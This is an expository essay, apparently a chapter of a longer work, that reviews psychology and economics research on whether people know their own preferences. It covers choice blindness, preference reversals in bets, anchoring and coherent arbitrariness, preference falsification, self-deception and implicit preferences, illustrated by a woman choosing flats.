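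Some older experiments suggest that people's feelings can change without them noticing. In one that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people with a fear of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to a calm heartbeat that they believed was their own. Afterwards, they approached a live boa constrictor more closely than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they were not heartbeats. Yet when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, the two groups gave much the same answers. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had already held their new opinion. These people could report their current opinion but had missed the change. The snake experiment comes closer to showing that people can fail to know their current feelings,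 but its evidence is that two groups gave similar answers, which a small study or a crude question could also produce.

Very few experiments test whether people know which values their choices serve. Morris and colleagues asked about traffic and kitchens rather than values such as comfort or status. The nearest evidence comes from a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* describes how they adapted the card trick to a survey of moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements. Half the people rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime. A slip of paper then came off the page and exposed versions of some statements that meant the opposite,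 while the ratings stayed the same. Participants then read out and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

69% of participants accepted at least one reversal of their stated views, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Hall and colleagues had expected people to miss more reversals of abstract principles than of issues, because principles leave more room for exceptions. But participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, and the difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for political activity. Even when people had marked the end of the scale, they missed about a third of the reversals.

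People were no worse at noticing reversed statements about general principles than about particular issues. But the survey tested only whether they would stick to a principle, not whether they acted on it. Someone who misses a reversed statement about welfare might still consistently choose in line with his original answer, while someone who catches every reversal might never act on any of the principles.

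A political version of the experiment covered more familiar questions. Before the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered voters' answers on issues such as petrol tax and unemployment benefit. Voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. After seeing the score, 10% switched from firm support for one side to firm support for the other, and another 19% went from firm support to undecided. About half of those who did not change their position said they had ignored the score because of their ideology or how they had voted before. They still knew which side they were on, even though they had lost track of their views on the issues. But knowing one's side is only a little like knowing one's values, since a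 person can vote for the same party for decades without being able to say what it stands for.

*Depolarizing American voters* reports a similar shift, in which false feedback made people see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to rival candidates. Its suggested explanation is that people look at their survey answers and infer why they gave them. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of the man at the party, except that here people infer their convictions from written answers.

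So there is strong evidence that people misreport which features drive their choices, but mainly when those features are influences they would not think of as reasons. The evidence that people misreport which option they prefer is weak, and hardly anyone has tested whether they misreport their general values. Suppose the woman accurately tells the agent that a central location matters far more to her than quiet. He can now find her a better flat, but neither of them knows whether she wants to live centrally for company, for status or for the short walk to work, and a flat that offers one of these might not offer the others.

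The surveys also raise the more basic possibility that someone who will defend either side of a question within minutes never had a settled view to report. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept this, because it would mean that about half the Swedish population has no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues in the country's public debate.

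## Is there nothing definite underneath?

If the woman never had a settled view about flats, her inability to describe one is not a failure of self-knowledge. The argument for this explanation is that people with a stored ranking of the options would give the same answer to any two questions about the same part of it. But people often answer differently when only the form of the question changes, or when someone first mentions a number unrelated to the options. On this view, they have no stored ranking of those options and must construct a preference when asked, so they had nothing to report before then.

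People who change their answers may still have definite preferences. A person with a definite ranking can misread a question, and the students in Agranov and Ortoleva's study, who changed their answers to identical questions, may have wanted a mixture of the two lotteries. Only differences that are too regular to be slips, and that no single ranking would produce, support the argument that there is nothing definite underneath. Even then, a person who has no ranking of two particular bets may have a firm ranking of many other things.

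### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Two bets can have almost the same average payoff but very different odds and prizes. The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The risky bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, suspected that people attend mostly to the odds when they choose between such bets and mostly to the prize when they put a price on one. If so, the same person might choose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the risky one.

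They had 173 male undergraduates choose between a safe bet and a risky bet in each of several pairs. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Both tasks ask which bet is worth more to the student, so a stored ranking should settle both. But 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. Across six pairs, the answers came out like this:

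| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the risky bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the risky bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether slips alone could produce these figures. Let *p* be the chance that a student truly prefers the safe bet, *r* the chance that he slips when choosing, and *s* the chance that he slips when pricing. He will choose the safe bet and price the risky one higher if he makes exactly one slip, in the right place, which has probability

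*p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*).

The opposite mismatch has probability *pr*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*s*. The figures in the table give *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.295, but *p*(1 − *p*) can't be more than 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when *p* is one half, and the two mismatches would then be equally common, but one was almost 14 times as common as the other.

The effect persisted when people played for real money. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Before a final round, the experimenter reminded each student of his earlier choices and prices and invited him to reconsider. Six students still priced the risky bet higher every time they had chosen the safe one, and five more did so some of the time.

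The likely cause is that the two tasks call for different methods. A student who prices a bet starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and then subtracts something for the odds and the possible loss. Subtracting too little hardly affects the price of a 99% chance of $4, but it inflates the price of a 33% chance of $16. A student choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the size of the possible losses affected only students' choices, and the size of the prizes affected only their prices. Researchers later tracked people's eyes and found that people looked more at the odds when choosing and more at the amounts when pricing.

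### Prices from a Social Security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Students said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lesser one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. An irrelevant number, known as an anchor, shifts all of a person's prices but leaves them in a sensible order.

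The students might just have been unsure what keyboards cost. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used a high-pitched scream played through headphones, because it has no market price and people can sample it in full. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people. They then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for screams of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, the 50-cent group for 60, and those who had heard no number for 44. People wanted more for longer screams, about 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 and 66 for a minute. The groups' prices were no closer together after nine rounds.

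The first number people considered mattered most. In a later experiment, people heard three different unpleasant sounds, each with its own suggested payment. One group's suggestions rose from 10 cents to 50 and then 90, and the other group's fell from 90 to 10. For the last sound, people who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, though they had just considered 90, while people who started at 90 asked for 63, though they had just considered 10. If they had taken the numbers as hints about how bad the sounds were, the order should have made no difference.

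### How an accident could look like a taste

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A shopper might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If a shop offers her the ordinary bottle at $25, her range does not determine whether she buys it, but she still has to choose. If she buys it, she sets a precedent, and she will buy the rare bottle too if it also costs $25. Someone who remembered all her past choices and kept every new one consistent with them would pass Afriat's test with a perfect score, but her consistency would come from her memory.

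*The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián, 2019) explains that economists usually call preferences coherent only if they are internally consistent, stable over time and unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation. The wine buyer meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but she fails the third, which nobody can check from her purchases alone.

This could explain both the woman's consistent choices and her inability to explain them. Suppose it was raining on the first trip, and she liked the small central flat because it was near the station. On the second trip, she used her first choice as a guide, and by the tenth she had a long record of choosing such flats. The agent would see a steady taste, but she couldn't tell him the reason for it because she had never compared centrality with quiet. With enough clients, he could test this idea by sending half of them to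 a central flat first on a wet day and the other half on a dry one. If the weather on the first day still affected their choices months later, he would know that what looked like a taste had started by accident.

However, anchors seem to affect prices more than they affect rankings of very different things. In a version of the scream experiment with longer sounds and larger payments, Ariely and colleagues had 90 students rank five minutes of the scream among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Students with high Social Security numbers had demanded $5.76 on average for the sounds, and those with low numbers $3.55, but both groups ranked the scream about the same. The woman is choosing between very different flats at the same rent, which is more like ranking annoyances than pricing them. An anchor could easily change how much rent she would pay without changing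 which flat she wants.

Other results are harder to limit in this way. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people to choose between hearing the scream and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, a sports drink. To avoid the drink, people who had first considered one minute of the scream would put up with it for 82 seconds on average, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes. Faced with two minutes of the scream, the average person in the first group would choose the drink, while the average person in the second would choose the scream. The duration people happened to consider first had changed which option they preferred, even though no money was involved.

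An anchor may even affect whether people think something is good or bad. Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, describes an experiment in which half the students in a class considered whether they would pay $10 to hear their professor recite Walt Whitman for ten minutes, and the other half considered whether they would listen if they were paid $10. When all the students then put a value on shorter readings, the first group offered to pay and the second wanted to be paid, and both named larger amounts for longer readings. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, conclude that people sometimes have no pre-existing sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

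### Chater's improvising mind

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, goes much further in his book *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and preferences, but improvise them from moment to moment and then mistake them for ones they already had.

One of Chater's examples is Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train near the end of Tolstoy's novel. No reader can discover whether she really wanted to die, because there are no facts about her beyond the text. Chater thinks that if a real Anna survived and a doctor asked why she had jumped, she would interpret her own behaviour much as a reader does, and that no inner fact would make one interpretation the true one.

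He supports this with evidence from vision. People feel that they see a whole room in colour and detail, but they see only a small patch sharply at any moment. The rest seems to be there because whenever they wonder about a corner, they look at it and see the detail. In the same way, Chater argues, people believe that they have a stock of motives because an answer comes whenever they ask themselves what they want. He says their behaviour is regular because each new thought draws on memories of earlier ones, as a judge can follow precedent without a written code. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, apply this explanation to the Social Security numbers, whose influence can last through a long run of decisions and produce stable patterns of revealed preference.

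The comparison with vision only partly supports Chater's view. Someone who looks at the same corner twice sees the same chair because the chair is still there. Something also kept the students' judgements of the scream steady. Whatever number they had heard first, they wanted more money for a longer scream, and they had no precedent to copy because they had never priced a scream before. Chater could reply that their ears and nerves reacted consistently but that they had no stored rate for exchanging seconds of screaming for cents. That is plausible, but it means that something definite lies beneath the choice, even if it is less than a ranking.

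The reversals support the same conclusion. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce one kind of mismatch, and got it far more often than the opposite kind. This worked only because the students had regular methods for choosing and pricing bets, which used the same prizes and odds in different ways. An observer who knew those methods could predict both the choice and the price. A constructed preference can have as much structure as a cake, which doesn't exist until someone makes it but comes out much the same each time if the ingredients and recipe don't change.

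### Do the effects hold up?

The economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the first scream experiment and reported in 2014 that it had failed to replicate. Their 50-cent group asked for about 29% more than their 10-cent group, roughly half the original difference. If the anchor had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson answered that the new experiment was too imprecise to show a failure to replicate. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to pull them down, and people would probably have rounded answers such as 3 or 6 cents to 5. Measured in percentages, the data were compatible both with no effect and with an effect much larger than the original. Simonsohn, who repeats the Social Security experiment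 with his students every year, reported that it had worked again with a ticket to see the comedian Jerry Seinfeld.

Later work has had mixed results. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on anchoring of every kind and puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who has seen a high number gives a higher answer than about 80% of those who have seen a low one. But the results vary widely between studies, and many concern estimates of facts. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that anchors move such estimates reliably but that studies of preferences have had inconsistent results. In a large experiment with a bottle of wine, where sellers could see that the first price was random, the anchor had no detectable effect.

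Problems with another of Ariely's papers are also a reason to put less weight on the original numbers. In September 2026, a journal retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines that he had co-written, after Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson found evidence that someone had tampered with its data. Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he did not know how this had happened. The 2003 paper is not among the four papers of his that Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* lists as retracted or under an expression of concern. But the 2013 defence of it relied partly on a statistical check for selective reporting, which is not designed to detect invented data. The evidence for coherent arbitrariness therefore has to come mainly from other researchers, who have found a real but unreliable effect on prices.

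The evidence for preference reversals is stronger. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran an experiment intended to show that reversals came from flaws in the psychologists' methods, but the reversals persisted.

### Plott and the effect of practice

Plott later proposed that people do have definite preferences but have to discover them. Under his *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996), a person facing an unfamiliar task first responds impulsively. With practice, feedback and a reason to care about the result, their choices come to reflect what they really want. On this view, Lichtenstein and Slovic observed people at the start of this process. Grether and another economist, James Cox, found support for the hypothesis in 1996. They had students price bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds most of the conflict between the students' prices and their choices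 had disappeared.

But prices can also settle because people get into a habit or copy one another. To test whether people are discovering what something is worth to them, researchers can start two groups at different prices and see whether practice brings them together. Ariely and colleagues did this with 53 students, who bid against each other in small groups for the chance to earn money by hearing the scream. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and the others a payment of $1. Over nine auctions, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two sets of groups remained. The average payment for a scream was 8 cents in the first set and 59 cents in the second. If the students were discovering what the noise was worth to them, it is hard to see why the price depended on the payment they had first considered.

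Nine auctions are not a lifetime, and Schilbach thinks that such effects probably matter less where people have experience. Experience of gambling, at least, did not prevent reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic found them again in 1973 on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, among gamblers playing for real money. (Gamblers rarely have to name a selling price for a bet, however, so they may have been practised at only one of the two tasks.)

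Even if Plott is right, his account is of limited help to the woman, because she may rent only five or six flats in her life and will get even less practice at weighing comfort against belonging.

### No ranking, an incomplete one or several

"Nothing definite underneath" can mean three things. A person may have *no ranking* of the options, so that any of them could come first depending on how the question is asked. They may have an *incomplete ranking*, which puts some options above others and leaves the rest unordered. Or they may have *several competing rankings*, each fairly definite, and the situation determines which one they act on.

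The claim that people have no ranking fits the evidence worst. Almost all the business students ranked the better wine above the worse one, whatever their Social Security numbers. Hardly anyone in the earlier lottery experiments changed their answer when one lottery was clearly better, and everyone would rather hear ten seconds of screaming than a minute. These results would be hard to explain if people made up every preference from nothing.

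Anchoring fits well with the idea that people's rankings are incomplete. An anchor matters when it falls inside the range that a person's existing preferences leave open, and it should matter little outside that range. A student may not know whether a keyboard is worth $16 or $56 to her, but she knows it isn't worth $5,000. This also suggests why anchoring effects vary so much between studies, since people will have wider ranges for some goods than for others.

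The bets look more like a case of competing rankings. Students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a scale from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later contradicted themselves by pricing the risky bet higher, and 3.06 if they priced the safe bet higher too. If they had no ranking of the two bets, they should have felt less sure when they contradicted themselves. Strong feelings can be mistaken, but the students' own accounts agree with the ratings. One student told the experimenter that choosing and pricing were "two different models", that neither was really accurate, and that he would not change them.

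Competing rankings also occur outside the laboratory. Špecián discusses an alcoholic who tries not to buy a bottle of vodka but buys it anyway. Some economists would say that he has a short-run self who prefers the vodka and a long-run self who prefers to stay sober. Both preferences may last for years and be entirely predictable, so his preferences are definite even though they don't fit into a single ranking.

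So the data favour an incomplete ranking for most of what people buy, and competing rankings where different tasks or moods direct attention to different features. If the woman's ranking is incomplete, she has never decided how much quiet she would give up for a central location, and a chance event early on may have decided it for her. If she has competing rankings, she may judge flats by the street when she is standing in it and by their size and quiet when she is in the agent's office. "Space and quiet" would then be an accurate report of one of her rankings, but not of the one she uses at viewings.

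### Does an incoherent person have reason to change?

The usual argument that people should make their preferences coherent is that someone could otherwise take their money through a series of trades called a *money pump*. Suppose a student prices the risky bet at $8 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather have the safe one. A trader sells him the risky bet for $8, lets him swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $4. The student has lost $4 and has no bet, and the trader can repeat the trades.

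Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting, has questioned whether this gives an incoherent person any reason to become more coherent. The student was content with every trade. Anyone who says he lost money for nothing is judging the whole series by one of his preferences and ignoring the others. Grace gives the example of a creature that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is willing to trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. Since it can repeat this for as long as its money lasts, it has in effect ranked being rich and being poor as equally good. It could approve of becoming more coherent, but it could equally approve of becoming less so. Grace notes that people, by contrast, don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and that they seem to become more coherent over time. She asks what pushes them in that direction.

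Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews suggest that people hold some preferences more firmly than others and can use the firm ones to correct the rest. The two researchers tried to talk 11 students out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three more did so only after the experimenter explained the money pump, and two refused. The three who changed their answers after hearing about the money pump presumably cared more about not losing money for nothing than about the exact price of a bet. Someone with an incomplete ranking can usually make this kind of correction, because their settled preferences include basic ones such as preferring more money to less. Grace's puzzle would apply in full to a creature that held all its preferences equally firmly, because it would have no firmer preferences to correct the others with.

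The pump gives the student a reason to change something, but no reason to choose one change over another. He can lower his price for the risky bet or start choosing it. Either would stop the trader, but neither brings him closer to a preference he already had, unless one of his two methods was simply a mistake. Changing also takes effort. Lichtenstein and Slovic point out that rough methods of judging bets save thought and may lead to results close to the best available, as long as nobody has set up the situation to exploit them. The two students who refused could protect themselves with less effort, by turning down the trader's second offer without deciding which bet was worth more.

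## Is the truth there but unwelcome?

The woman may have a definite preference after all, such as wanting an address that will impress her colleagues, and a reason to keep it quiet. She may be hiding it from the agent, or from herself, even though she describes every central flat to her colleagues and has never asked how big one is. Either way, her choices have an explanation other than the one she gives.

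### Ten neighbours and a mayor

Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the definitions of Timur Kuran, who introduced the term in 1987. A person's private preference is the one they would express without social pressure, and their public preference is the one they convey to others. They falsify their preference when they choose a public preference that differs from their private one.

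*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. It argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a minor event can bring down a government that seemed secure. Suppose ten neighbours all dislike the mayor, and each will protest once enough others are protesting. One will protest alone, two need two others each, and the remaining seven need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others. The first neighbour protests alone, and the mayor appears to have the support of the other nine. Then one of the two who needed two others becomes a little braver and needs only one. She joins, which brings in the neighbour who still needed two, then the one who needed three, and soon all ten are protesting, although nobody's opinion of the mayor has changed.

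The fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised even the people who took part, and Kuran explained it in the same way. But a revolution is a poor measure of what people wanted beforehand, because once a government has fallen, people have an incentive to say they always opposed it. They may then falsify their preferences in the other direction.

Surveys can measure concealment more directly. In a *list experiment*, half the respondents see a few harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell who they are. In 2020, the political scientists Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor combined 30 years of these experiments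 and compared the results with answers to direct questions. The two typically differed by less than ten percentage points, and on some subjects the difference was close to zero.

A difference of a few points could change the result of a referendum, but it is too small to explain why so many people give poor accounts of what they want. However, list experiments detect only what people knowingly conceal, so they miss self-deception.

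### The press secretary

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a false story doesn't have to keep track of the true one as well, or risk looking nervous, as a liar does.

The same reasoning applies to ideals. Professing high ideals wins people approval and trust, while acting in their own interest brings them money, partners and safety. They can have both as long as others don't notice the mismatch, but others watch for it. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) note that people are often sceptical of public acts of virtue, a tendency psychologists call virtue discounting. People are therefore most convincing when they sincerely believe in their own ideals, because there is no pretence to detect.

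The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this mechanism in a 2019 experiment. After people took an intelligence test, the researchers told some of them that they could later earn money by persuading others that they had done well. These people became more confident about their own results, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. So the prospect of persuading others can change what people believe about their own abilities, though the experiment did not test beliefs about motives.

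Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler apply the idea to motives in their book *The Elephant in the Brain*. Hanson explains their reasoning in the interview *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Many social rules concern motives, such as the rule that people may hit someone by accident but not on purpose. People therefore need an acceptable account of their motives ready in case anyone accuses them. Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who explains decisions without having made them. He adds that people's awareness of their motives varies a great deal. They are more candid with a lover or in a bar than in a school application letter, and they accept hidden motives more easily in parts of life that they don't hold dear, as when an atheist readily believes that people go to church for the company.

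For each of ten areas of life, the book takes the usual explanation of people's behavior, collects facts it doesn't account for, and proposes a motive that explains them better. People say that they go to college to learn. But according to Hanson, the final year raises a graduate's later pay about three times as much as other years do, although students don't learn more in it. He also used to sit in on classes at Stanford without registering, and nobody minded, which is odd if students are paying so much for the teaching. He and Simler conclude that students are mainly there to show that they are clever, conscientious and willing to conform. They accept that some people do want to learn, and Hanson compares this to the excuse "the dog ate my homework", which works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework.

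These facts are better evidence about employers than about students. If employers pay graduates more, students can enrol to get a better job, with no hidden motive, and many will say that this is why they enrolled. To show self-deception, researchers need to find people who believe something flattering about themselves despite having evidence against it.

Memory experiments come closest to showing that the truth is there but unwelcome. Yale University's *Study suggests selfish people maintain self-image by memory lapses* describes work by the psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues, who asked people to recall how generous they had been. Selfish people tended to remember giving more than they had, even when they could earn money by remembering correctly. The error occurred mainly among people who had fallen short of their own standard of fairness, and it disappeared when they didn't feel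 responsible for the unfair split. Ordinary forgetting would not follow that pattern. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, compares such disavowals to the way people fail to recognise their own recorded voice when they feel bad about themselves, and argues that self-deception makes unethical behaviour easier.

Other selfish behaviour seems to be deliberate. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, ran three studies with 256 people, using a game in which one player decides how to split money with another. Players' actions didn't match what they said, and they behaved differently when real money was involved. They were willing to let a coin toss decide the split only if they could misreport the result. Someone who believed she was fair would have no reason to avoid a toss she couldn't misreport, so these players seem to have known in advance that they would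 misreport it.

A gap between ideals and conduct doesn't have to involve deception. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* reports evidence for two rival explanations: some people only want to look moral, and others sincerely intend to be moral but give up when they see what they would have to sacrifice. In one experiment in *Being good to look good*, 69 of 201 people kept $8 of $10 for themselves, and the rest split it evenly. Those who kept more judged their own split more leniently than observers judged the same split by somebody else. But people who rated their own moral character more highly were somewhat more likely to split the money evenly, so their ideals were not only a matter of appearance.

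### Would ideals or actions give way?

Hanson had outlined much of this picture in July 2003, in the mailing-list post he wrote when the argument over the word "want" stalled. He suggested that most people profess high ideals but follow them mainly because of social pressure, and deceive themselves enough that they usually don't see the conflict. A minority are less hypocritical, because they either live up to their ideals or have lowered them to match their behaviour. He asked how far humans or their descendants might reduce their hypocrisy, whether they would do so by changing their ideals or their actions, and whether the change would be good.

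Hanson considered three ways it might happen. One was preaching, which people have long tried without much success. He thought that explaining how self-deception evolved might make preaching work better, but he saw little sign of this in the behaviour of those who understand the subject best.

Hanson also considered transparency. Hypocrisy evolved in small tribes where people could see most of what their neighbours did, and a future society might even let people see each other's thoughts. But he warned that social pressure could increase hypocrisy on some issues.

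The last was what he called a more totalitarian democracy. One vote has almost no effect on the voter's life, apart from how voters see themselves, so people tend to vote for their ideals. The more of life elections controlled, the more those ideals would determine what people did. Competition between countries might limit this, since some ideals would make a country weaker, but a world government would face less of that pressure.

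Hanson did not say whether people's actions would change to match their ideals or the reverse, and his examples support both outcomes. Government by vote would pull actions towards ideals, but transparency could work either way. A man whose neighbours can see that he gives nothing to charity might start giving, but if he can see that they give nothing either, he might stop pretending to care. It is also not obvious that actions should change to match ideals, since the ideals Hanson listed include racial purity and uncompromising revenge.

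The letting agent has a small version of this problem. If he discovers that the woman wants status, he still has to decide whether to serve that wish or her professed love of quiet. His own morals are likely to influence his decision. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe) builds on earlier findings that people's beliefs about what someone else values depend on whether they approve of that person's behaviour. An agent who looks down on snobbery may decide that she really loves quiet and has a weakness for good addresses. A cynical agent may decide that she really wants status, but evidence that she wants it doesn't show that she wants nothing else.

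### Goals on a list and goals in a story

If people have some motives for display and others that guide what they do, different kinds of question might bring out different motives. The psychologist Jeremy Frimer and colleagues tested this in 2014. Hanson's blog post *Abstractly Ideal, Concretely Selfish*, reprinted in the collection *Our Thinking*, discusses their study and quotes it at length. Frimer and colleagues distinguish the self as *actor*, the person as others see and judge them, from the self as *agent*, the person pursuing what they want. They argue that people who rate how important listed goals are see themselves from outside, as if watching a video of themselves driving. People who describe their lives in their own words are more like someone imagining being at the wheel.

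When people rated goals, their ratings suggested that they cared equally about helping themselves and helping others. When they described their goals in their own words, the goals were mainly about helping themselves. This difference appeared in both individualist and collectivist cultures but was larger in individualist ones. In the next study, other people played a very moral or very selfish character. The rated goals resembled those of the moral characters, and the goals described in people's own words resembled those of the selfish ones.

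In the last study, participants said that their narrated motives were the more realistic and their rated motives the more idealistic. Their narratives became more moral when the researchers asked them to think idealistically, and their ratings became more selfish when they were asked to think realistically. This counts against a strong theory of self-deception, because people who can identify the more realistic account of their motives when asked can't have hidden it from themselves very well.

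The format may also explain part of the difference. People can easily rate both "helping my family" and "earning more" as very important, but a story about pursuing a goal has to be about somebody, usually the person telling it. A nurse who describes a night shift will mention her sore feet and her pay, but she may still care about her patients. Ratings and stories are both things people say, so we can't tell from either which goals drive people's choices.

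Hanson has also looked for denial in polls. In *What Do Humans Want?*, he asked people which of 16 goals they most fundamentally wanted for themselves, their associates and their community. Liberty came first, followed by meaning, health and happiness. Pleasure came 15th and respect came last. He then asked about seven scopes separately, from the respondent at that moment to all creatures in the multiverse. On average, respect and pleasure were still the bottom two. Many scholars believe people want both very much, so Hanson concluded his respondents were in substantial denial about their goals.

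This conclusion needs more support than the polls provide. A low ranking for respect is evidence of denial only if the scholars are right, and it is equally good evidence that they are wrong, at least about the people who answer Hanson's polls. He acknowledges that some results may reflect his followers' tastes. A reader from Australia thought the list seemed American, and pointed out that people without peace and safety would put those first. The options also overlap, so someone who wants pleasure may well choose happiness, and someone who wants respect may choose connection or power. The word "fundamentally" could also affect the answers, because a person might want respect mainly for the friends and work it brings.

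The details of the polls also fit fairly well with people answering honestly. Respect ranked highest when people considered their community, and pleasure when they considered their own lifetime, which is where an honest person might want them. A better test would look at what people give up. People who rank respect last probably want it more than they admit if they will give up as much money for a prestigious job title as people who rank it first.

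### A balcony as cover

Some choices let a person act on an unwelcome preference while giving a different reason for the choice. Suppose a building stands on the corner of a famous avenue and an ordinary side street, with an entrance on each. An agent offers a woman two flats that differ only in their address, and she takes the one on the side street because she thinks it is silly to care about addresses. But whenever one flat has a balcony and the other has a larger kitchen, she takes the one on the avenue, whichever feature it has.

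| The two flats on offer | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Avenue with balcony, side street with balcony | Side street |
| Avenue with kitchen, side street with kitchen | Side street |
| Avenue with balcony, side street with kitchen | Avenue |
| Avenue with kitchen, side street with balcony | Avenue |

No single ranking fits all four choices. She can't be choosing based on the balcony, because in the last two rows she takes it once and gives it up once. She chooses the side street when the address is the only difference, and the avenue when another difference could explain her choice.

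Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, use this pattern to define an *implicit preference*, which is one that has more influence when the options also differ in other ways. In their own example, a hiring manager always picks the woman when two candidates have the same qualification, and the man when one has an MBA and the other a PhD. They write the value of option *x*, when a person compares it with option *z*, as

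*u*(*x*, *z*) = *v*(*x*) + Σ *x*ᵢ *κ*ᵢ *θ*ᵢ(*x*, *z*).

*v* is the explicit value of the option. For each attribute *i*, *x*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which version the option has, *κ*ᵢ is the direction of the implicit preference, and *θ*ᵢ is its influence in that comparison. Suppose the woman's explicit value is 3 for either side-street flat and 0 for either avenue flat, and she has an implicit preference for the avenue. If only the address differs, the influence is 1, so the side street scores 3 − 1 = 2, the avenue scores 0 + 1 = 1, and she chooses the side street. If the flats also differ in another way, the influence rises to 2, so the side street scores 3 − 2 = 1, the avenue scores 0 + 2 = 2, and she switches to the avenue.

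Cunningham and de Quidt show that three kinds of person would choose like this. One wants the avenue but follows a rule against choosing a flat for its address alone. Another wants the avenue but worries about what her choice will reveal to other people or to herself. The third has a good feeling about flats on the avenue that she would disregard if she could identify its source. She can do so when only the address differs, but when the balcony differs as well, she may attribute the feeling to the balcony.

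The last possibility means the pattern doesn't have to come from a shameful motive. Cunningham and de Quidt (2016), in *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice*, imagine someone who views one apartment on a sunny day and another on a cloudy day. If the apartments are identical, the person doesn't mind which they get, but if they are in different buildings, the person tends to prefer the one they saw in the sun. Nobody has a reason to conceal a liking for sunshine, so this is closer to the stocking study, in which people failed to notice an influence. Cunningham and de Quidt suggest that earlier choices could separate the cases, because they will constrain someone concerned about appearances but not someone learning what influences her.

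The best evidence that people use excuses to be selfish comes from experiments by the economist Christine Exley. Participants chose between lotteries and sure payments, with the money going either to them or to a charity. They were more willing to accept risk when the lottery paid them and the sure payment went to the charity, and less willing when the lottery paid the charity, as though risk gave them an excuse not to give. Cunningham and de Quidt reanalysed the choices of 86 participants at seven odds. They classed the 44 people (51%) who showed this pattern at least once as implicitly selfish. Of these, 33 showed it at two or more of the odds.

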